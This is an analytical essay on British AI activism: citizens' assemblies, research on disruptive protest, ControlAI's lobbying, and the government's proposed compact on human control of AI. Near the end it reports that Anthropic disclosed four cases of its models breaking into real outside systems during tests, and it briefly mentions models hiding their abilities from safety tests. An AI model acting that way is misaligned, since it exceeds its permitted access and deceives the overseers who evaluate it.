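The method of selection is only partly known. A lottery form from the House of the People advertised a second sitting for 19 to 22 February 2026. Anyone in the UK could apply, and the organisers promised to weight the draw by age, geography, gender, income level, ethnicity and disability. The AI Sitting may not have kept to that date or used that form. If it did use the form, it probably had the problem with worried volunteers described above. People who hear about a campaign group's lottery are more likely to share its views than people who get an unexpected letter, and the promised weighting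 did not cover political opinions or attitudes to AI.

More is known about the first sitting, which brought 85 members to London for three days in July 2025. According to its website, a "democratic lottery" made the members far more representative than the House of Lords, though that is a low standard. Before the event, however, The Canary reported a plan for 100 members, half chosen by lottery and half nominated by their communities.

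The members backed a wealth tax, stronger anti-corruption laws and an immediate arms embargo on countries violating international law, according to Byline Times' *‘House of the People’ Citizens’ Assembly Provides Alternative to UK’s Far-Right Descent* (2025). The organisers say that over 85% agreed on the top priorities, including cutting ties with Israel and giving more power to citizens' assemblies. Wealth taxes are popular in Britain, but such broad agreement on cutting ties with Israel suggests that the members weren't typical of the country, or that they hadn't heard a strong case against it.

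The sitting cost £80,000, according to Molly May-Shelton, a co-founder of Assemble. She told The Canary that 80% of this went on hotels and transport, and that most assemblies like it cost over £1 million. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000 for a longer process, so her comparison probably overstates the saving. By her figures, only £16,000 was left for everything else, including recruitment and facilitators. Volunteers can do much of that work, but they are likely to be supporters of the campaign.

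Whether the AI Sitting was the first depends on what counts as "major". In 2023 Connected by Data, a campaign for giving communities a say over data, ran a People's Panel on AI with 11 members of the public during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) records that people from Google and techUK responded to the panel's seven recommendations. In Liverpool, a residents' assembly spent four full days writing a charter of 11 principles for AI and data. Civic Data Cooperative (2025) called the assembly "very successful", mainly because the process had worked well.

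In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 people made 20 proposals in November 2025, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). An assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, considered the narrower question of how its own local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can carry out many of these itself, so they have a better chance of being carried out than proposals about the whole industry.

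British campaigners had been asking for a national assembly well before Pull the Plug existed. Davies (2024), in *UK Coalition for Public Deliberation on AI*, proposed holding one before March 2025 to prepare an agenda for AI legislation. Ryan Mizzen's UK Parliament petition, mentioned earlier, opened in March 2025 and received 85 signatures, far short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. The low count is weak evidence that the public dislikes the idea, because few people search the petitions website for causes that nobody has publicised, but it does show there was no organised demand for it. By March 2026 a coalition of campaign groups was asking ministers for binding assemblies, as MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports.

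### What "binding" could mean

Parliament can make or unmake any law, and it can't stop a later Parliament from repealing its laws. No assembly's decision could therefore be permanently protected from politicians. But Parliament or ministers could use several methods to make a decision harder to ignore.

The weakest way to make an assembly binding is a promise. Ministers could announce in advance that they will do whatever it decides, as Macron more or less did. British courts would be very unlikely to enforce this. In 2008 Stuart Wheeler, a businessman, asked the High Court to hold the government to a promise of a referendum on a European treaty. He lost, and the judges thought such promises were a matter for politics.

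A law could instead require ministers to answer each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had a similar arrangement since 2019. Ministers could still say no, so this isn't binding in the sense Pull the Plug seems to intend, but they couldn't ignore the report. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny's *Citizens assemblies, deliberative democracy and neighbourhood governance* lists a formal commitment to respond as one possible status for an assembly's output, alongside advice and, less commonly, a binding decision. It warns that participants may lose trust if they don't know which of these applies.

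The strongest version is a law that takes effect automatically. Parliament has done this with a referendum. When it asked voters in 2011 whether to change the system for electing MPs, the Act already contained the new system and required a minister to bring it into force after a Yes vote, though voters said no. Parliament could do the same for an assembly on, say, live facial recognition. The Act could contain one set of rules banning police use and another allowing it under licence, and require the minister to bring in whichever set won 60 of the assembly's 100 votes. If neither did, the present rules would continue. A later Parliament could repeal the Act, but it would have to do so openly.

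Parliament has also delegated decisions for long periods. Since 1998 the Bank of England has set interest rates without needing a minister's approval. MPs have not taken that power back, though they could at any time.

An assembly's choices can take effect automatically only if they are specific enough to be law. A vote for "transparent AI" would leave ministers to decide what transparency requires, and they could satisfy it with almost anything. Most of what real assemblies produce is closer to Liverpool's principles than to a draft Act. If someone has to write the options beforehand, that person gains much of the power the campaign wants to give the members.

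British law also has limited reach. An assembly could ban a product in Britain or stop a hospital from buying it, but it couldn't stop an American company from training a more powerful model in Texas. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a global assembly, independent of governments and the leading AI companies, to set the pace of development. That matches the scale of the problem better, but governments would still have to enforce its decisions, including the American and Chinese governments, which have the most to lose from a slowdown.

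### Who sets the question?

An assembly can only answer the question its organisers set, and they also choose most of the witnesses. Members who hear two days of evidence about job losses and surveillance will probably vote differently from members who hear two days about cancer diagnosis. Campaigners have an obvious reason to steer both the question and the evidence. The coalition that asked for binding assemblies in March also asked for a global pause on the most advanced AI research, so at least some of its members already knew which answer they wanted.

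Governments also frame the questions that assemblies discuss. Climate Assembly UK discussed how to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Extinction Rebellion, which wanted a much earlier date, complained that the most important point had been settled in advance. The government's *People’s Panel on Digital ID*, for up to 120 people, was part of a consultation on plans that ministers had already announced.

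The usual remedy is to share control of the evidence among people who disagree. An AI company, a trade union and a civil liberties group could each choose some of the witnesses for an AI assembly, and the members could call others and change the question if they thought it was loaded. This would deal with most of the objection. It would also make the assembly less useful to any campaign that wanted a particular result, and Pull the Plug should accept that if it is sincere about letting people decide.

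### Do the members know enough?

Critics of Pull the Plug's demand point out that large parts of the public have been badly wrong about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power. But this argument is about people who haven't studied the subject. Assembly members are paid to study it, and most MPs aren't AI experts either. Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* describes how members of the 2023 People's Panel came to see the technology as less magical and grew more hopeful about its uses as they learned what AI systems can't do.

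A week of learning prepares an assembly for only some decisions. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that it isn't enough to believe in deliberation, and that one has to look closely at where assemblies are particularly well suited. Whether the police should scan crowds to catch a few wanted people depends mostly on what sort of country people want to live in, and a nurse or a plumber can answer that as well as an engineer can. Whether a safety test would reveal that a model is hiding its abilities is a technical question that a vote won't help answer.

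How much risk of extinction to accept is a question for everyone, but the size of the risk is a technical matter on which experts disagree enormously. Mizzen's petition cited Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance within 30 years, while other prominent researchers put it near zero. Assembly members could hear from both sides, but they would have little basis for choosing between them except which witness seemed more trustworthy.

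### Would AI change too fast?

Ireland took more than two years to go from its assembly's first meeting on abortion to a new law, and France took nearly two years on climate. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. An assembly that spent six months on the dangers of one kind of system might report after people had moved on to another.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* answers that panels chosen by lot can reconvene very quickly, and that several could work on different parts of the subject at once. Taiwan has shown that a panel can be fast. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss fake investment adverts, many of them made with AI. A law against online fraud followed within months. Audrey Tang, then the minister, has since discussed assemblies on AI with Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’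 Assemblies in AI Governance*. But Taiwan's panel dealt with a narrow problem that nearly everybody wanted to solve, and few questions about AI are that easy.

A permanent assembly would also save time, because nobody would have to design and fund a new one for each question. Participants at an event in Edinburgh called for a permanent assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026). The 99 participants had a professional or other stake in the subject and were not a random sample, so their support is weak evidence of what the public wants.

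Elected bodies are slow too. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between. Slowness is a bigger problem for anyone writing detailed rules about AI than for anyone deciding on aims and limits, which go out of date more slowly.

### Would it bypass elected politicians?

A binding assembly would have power over people who never chose it. Voters can remove an MP who makes a bad decision about AI, but assembly members go home when their report is finished. If their decision eliminated thousands of jobs, voters couldn't hold anyone accountable for it at the next election.

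Supporters see some advantage in members being unelected. Members don't need donations or a second term, so companies have less to offer them, and they can say unpopular things, as the Irish assembly did. The Canary reports that some campaigners go much further and propose replacing the House of Lords with a national citizens' assembly that has the power to legislate. The Lords aren't elected either, though the Commons can usually override them.

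Most standard replies to this objection depend on the assembly being advisory. In *Blueprint for Democratic Wellbeing*, Escobar and Elstub (2026) offer four illustrative designs for connecting citizens' panels with the UK's parliaments, which they discussed with parliamentary representatives and officials. Ian Murray, the minister responsible for digital ID, told PoliticsHome that he would like to see more deliberative democracy in government policymaking. He was talking about panels that contribute to a consultation, after which ministers still decide.

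Pull the Plug can't use those replies and still call the assemblies "binding". Its better answer is that MPs would choose which decision to hand over, set the limits in an Act, and answer to voters for doing so. This works for a narrow question like facial recognition but badly for the whole of AI policy, because MPs would be promising to carry out decisions on jobs, defence, policing and public spending before knowing what they were.

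## Does disruptive protest help or harm the cause?

Disruptive protest usually makes the protesters less popular and their issue more prominent. Researchers disagree about whether it helps or harms the cause itself, and most effects they find are small. Almost all their studies concern older causes, such as climate change and animal rights. Nobody seems to have tested how people react when activists interrupt an AI event, and there is no sign that an interruption has changed British policy on AI.

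### The cost of annoying people

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on protests that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants learned about a movement that used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and then said how far they supported it. Extreme tactics lowered support for the movement and, in five of the six experiments, for its central issue. The causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, so conservatives' dislike of left-wing protesters doesn't fully explain the result.

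In the later experiments, the researchers also looked at why this happened. People thought the extreme tactics were immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and stopped seeing them as people like themselves. The "dilemma" in the title is that the same tactics can also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions.

James Özden, who founded Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, thinks such experiments leave out publicity. He points out that every participant in *Feinberg et al., 2020* hears about the protest, whichever kind it is, whereas in ordinary life a peaceful march may get no coverage. If a march reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2 in every 100, it gains 200 supporters. A blockade that wins over only 1 in 100 but reaches a million people gains 10,000. But the argument depends on disruption winning over more people than it puts off. If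 the blockade instead puts off 1 in every 100, the cause loses 10,000 supporters.

The best British evidence on that point is Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a post on preliminary results. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest in the two years to October 2025 and picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not.

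| Measure | People who read nothing | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13 |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5 |

Vandeweerdt gives these changes as plain percentages but appears to mean percentage points. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change. The researchers lean towards calling the protests beneficial, because they think policy support matters more than how people identify. Of twelve colleagues they asked, six leaned the same way, one thought the loss of identity mattered more, and five thought it too uncertain to call.

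People in the comparison group read nothing, so some of the effect may come simply from being reminded of the environment. An article about a peaceful march might have had the same effect without putting anyone off. Feinberg and colleagues compared disruption with moderate protest, which is the more useful comparison for a group whose marches already get press coverage. The comparison with no coverage matters more to a group that journalists ignore.

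Larger studies outside the laboratory are less encouraging for campaigners. In *Social movements and public opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons tracked 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022 using Twitter data, Google searches and frequent surveys. The protests generally set off a burst of interest online but had little effect on political attitudes. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020.

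British results are similar. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity*, a University of Bristol study of the climate group Just Stop Oil, found that the group gained considerable media visibility but had limited success. Rogers, Özden and colleagues reported "mixed signals" after Animal Rising disrupted the 2023 Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. The protest made animal issues more prominent but did not clearly improve public attitudes.

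### Can disruption help moderate groups?

A group that makes itself unpopular may still help its allies. A movement's more disruptive groups can raise or lower support for its moderate groups, which researchers call the radical flank effect. A moderate group may look reasonable next to people throwing stones, or the public may decide that all the groups are the same.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the larger one, on climate change, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others read that its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everybody then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which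 lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

Average support for Global Warming Warning was 69.3 out of 100 among people who had read about the peaceful marches and 73.2 among those who had read about the stones. Those who had read about the stones were also more willing to sign its petition or attend its events, at 53.1 against 48.9. The experimenters separately varied how radical Climate Action Today's aims were, but this made no significant difference, so people seem to have judged the groups by what they did.

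In the other experiment, on animal rights, the disruptive group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. When the disruptive group's activists blocked traffic and covered delivery trucks in animal blood, its average support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, while the moderate group's rose from 5.01 to 5.25. Support for the wider cause did not fall in either experiment.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily contrast them. If the gap had been longer, or if opponents had insisted that the groups were one organisation, the moderates might have lost support instead. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports differing results from two smaller experiments, one with 485 people about a British university's catering and one with 455 about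 fracking in the United States.

In a 2024 paper, Markus Ostarek and others at Social Change Lab looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic on several days. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab's director wrote in Big Issue that awareness of the protest "made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth".

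The survey doesn't support a claim that strong. It had no comparison group of people whom the protests didn't reach, and a United Nations climate summit took place in Egypt at the same time. Someone who followed the climate news that fortnight could have heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without either causing the other. The result does agree with the experiments, though, and a large backlash would probably have been noticed.

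Pull the Plug does not fit this research neatly. It interrupts dinners, but it also organises marches and shares a local group with PauseAI, which rejects illegal protest. The public may not distinguish the two groups well enough for PauseAI to gain by contrast. Two minutes of shouting is far milder than throwing stones at cars, so any effect, helpful or harmful, would probably be smaller.

### Unpopular protesters, popular policies

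Social Change Lab also commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each around the climate protests of 2022, and reported the results in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of public support for climate policies*. Only 18% of people supported the protests. Support for climate policies should have fallen if dislike of the protesters carried over to their cause, but the surveys detected no fall.

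Critics of the surveys suspected that respondents gave answers they thought sounded good. A defender replied in *Protest movements how effective are they* that people eager to please would hardly have been so hostile to the protesters. This is fair, but surveys of this size can miss a change of a point or two.

People's opinions of the protesters and of the cause can move separately because they rest on different things. A driver stuck behind a blockade learns that the protesters will make her late for work, but she learns nothing new about the climate or the cost of insulating her house. If she already had a view on those, she has little reason to change it. An investor whose dinner is interrupted could likewise find the activists insufferable and still want stricter rules on AI.

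But the separation isn't complete. In Vandeweerdt's trial, enthusiasm for environmental policies grew less among the readers who moved furthest from calling themselves environmentalists. Feinberg and colleagues found that disruption damaged support for the issue itself in most of their experiments. An annoying protest is probably riskier with people who are still deciding whether an issue is for "people like me" than with people whose views are settled.

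### Is AI different from climate change?

Many people are still making up their minds about AI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that knowledge of AI was limited, pessimism about jobs was widespread, demand for government action was substantial, and the issue was not yet strongly polarising. By the time Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, most British people had been hearing about climate change for decades. Early protests about AI may therefore shape opinion more than Just Stop Oil's did, which could help or hurt the protesters. But Boffa and colleagues did not survey Britain or test reactions to protest.

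The target may matter too. Drivers on the M25 had no special responsibility for oil policy, whereas guests at a technology dinner have chosen to hear an Nvidia executive speak. The public may more readily forgive an interruption that inconveniences only those guests. This is plausible, but experiments about climate protests that block roads can't confirm it.

Existing studies of AI campaigning have tested its messages. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. The results appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the LessWrong forum. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores seem to be relative to the top one, not percentages of people who would act. More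 than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms happening now. Social Change Lab also found, according to Transformer, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But people may fear armed robots more than a data centre and still be more likely to sign a petition about the data centre.

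*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found extinction the least mobilising, but jobs and children came top. Both studies suggest that Pull the Plug's emphasis on present harms is more mobilising than PauseAI's emphasis on extinction. Since then, though, tens of thousands of people have signed up to PauseAI after Coxon's warning about extinction in September, and its November march was larger than Pull the Plug's in December. A resignation at Anthropic may have made a distant danger feel close, which would fit the finding about present harms.

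Another British trial gives Pull the Plug reason to be careful about its language. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on 3,493 adults. Texts about companies using the courts to shut down protest made people angry and changed their attitudes most. Texts about successful protests changed attitudes least, but were the only ones to get more people to click through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, with an increase of two percentage points.

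Most of Pull the Plug's rhetoric is about corporate power. If the results carry over to AI, this rhetoric may get people to agree without getting many of them to act. Examples of success would help, but the group has few, and Ostarek and colleagues report that 73% of people in the UK think protest rarely or never makes a difference.

Much of this British evidence comes from Social Change Lab, which both studies campaigners and advises them. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it asked for $52,750 and promised a workshop for practitioners. The organisation registers many of its trials in advance and publishes unflattering results, such as its mixed findings from the Grand National. Even so, more studies by people with no interest in helping protest movements would be welcome.

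### What British people want

Stricter rules on AI already have broad support in Britain. The LessWrong post cites polling in which 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, 15% think there is enough regulation now, and 84% worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults, also found that a large majority want more active regulation. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) describes a King's College London report that found public resistance to the rapid spread of chatbots and similar tools. Devlin, who leads the institute that published the report, writes that people are increasingly frustrated "at having no say in how [AI] is shaped".

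People can easily agree that a powerful technology should have a regulator, and such polls don't show how many would change their vote over it. Disruptive protest is therefore easier to justify as a way to raise the issue's priority than as a way to change minds. The largest effect in Vandeweerdt's trial was on how many people named the environment as a top problem. If something similar is true of AI, disruption could move a popular demand up the list of priorities without making anybody more favourable to the protesters.

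The voters who matter most to ministers may be the hardest for Pull the Plug to reach. According to *UK Compass*, the seats that decide elections lean more towards the right-wing party Reform UK than the country as a whole. Voters in those seats also rely more on traditional media and have stronger views on children's safety and national sovereignty. The group's complaints about chatbots and American control could appeal to them, but its links with Extinction Rebellion probably wouldn't.

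### The government's position

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

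A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for that order, since the companies building the most powerful systems are mostly American and Chinese. But it also lets the government postpone rules those companies might dislike, and other countries can delay an agreement for as long as they want.

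None of the campaigns got what it asked for. The compact's four subjects don't include citizens' assemblies. Burnham's warning about self-improving AI is much closer to PauseAI's worries than to Pull the Plug's complaints about copyright and jobs, but a principle of human control doesn't require any company to pause.

### Lobbying MPs

ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has tried to persuade politicians in private meetings. The effort began in December 2024 with about three people and no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures.

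These figures come from an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The authors declare an "obvious potential conflict of interest" and end by recommending more funding for ControlAI. Much of their data comes from ControlAI.

The signatures are public commitments, so they are harder to exaggerate than a claim of influence. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about half of the politicians it met who had not already backed the cause signed afterwards. Those who agreed to meet were probably more sympathetic than those who didn't reply. About 46 signatories were MPs, or 7% of the Commons, far short of the majority needed to pass a law.

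The campaign has led to some parliamentary work. In March 2026, MPs from three parties tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with ControlAI's input. The Commons had not considered it by early May. Tabling an amendment doesn't change the law, but this one is clearly linked to the people who lobbied for it.

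lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The most successful was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005. Some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The Big Ask had over 100 allied organisations and far more staff than ControlAI, and climate change was already a familiar issue. It shows that a large public campaign can help to produce a law without interrupting anyone's dinner.

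ControlAI's own supporters have been less productive. They sent more than 10,000 emails, which the authors credit with only five to ten signatures.

AI companies concentrate on ministers. According to the assessment, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department met industry about five times a week. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone from outside the industry combined.

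Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, such as discussing investment or the government's own computers, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. The comparison is also uneven because ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, and nobody has to disclose backbenchers' meetings with companies. Still, the count supports Pull the Plug's complaint about access. A campaign that can't get a meeting with the minister has more reason to protest in the street, whether or not such protests work.

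### What moved the government?

People who study movements can be too quick to credit protest. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab wrote that activists rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, and forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested Williams in January 2020, so his case can't explain that ban, though it may have helped campaigns elsewhere.

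The dates also rule out some claims about what influenced Burnham's plan. Pull the Plug's December march was five days after he announced it. PauseAI's march to Downing Street was nine days before the announcement, which left time to influence a speech but probably not to plan a G20 negotiation and a Cabinet committee. The October dinner protest was early enough to influence the plan, but hardly anybody heard about it, and no minister is known to have mentioned it.

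There is better evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted Burnham's plan than that any protest did. The resignation put the danger of losing control of AI into the news in September, and Haigh, Burnham's deputy, responded within days. Burnham's plan deals with the same danger. This doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the plan, since ministers could have been working on AI policy for months.

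Security incidents gave ministers another reason to act. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI tools since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Burnham's proposals on disclosing incidents and on independent checks are natural responses to such events, which his government would have faced even if nobody had marched.

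Protest could still have contributed indirectly. News about a resignation fades, but PauseAI had organisers and a sign-up page ready when people became alarmed, and two months later it brought about 1,000 of them to the prime minister's door. A minister who saw that crowd might have concluded that the worry would last. Proving this would take something like an official's notes or a former adviser's account, and none has appeared.

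A close match between a demand and a concession would also be good evidence. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter from more than 60 politicians complaining that Google DeepMind had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned to do so anyway, but the move addressed the letter's complaint. The government's admission of error over the Iver data centre is even easier to explain, because campaigners had taken the government to court.
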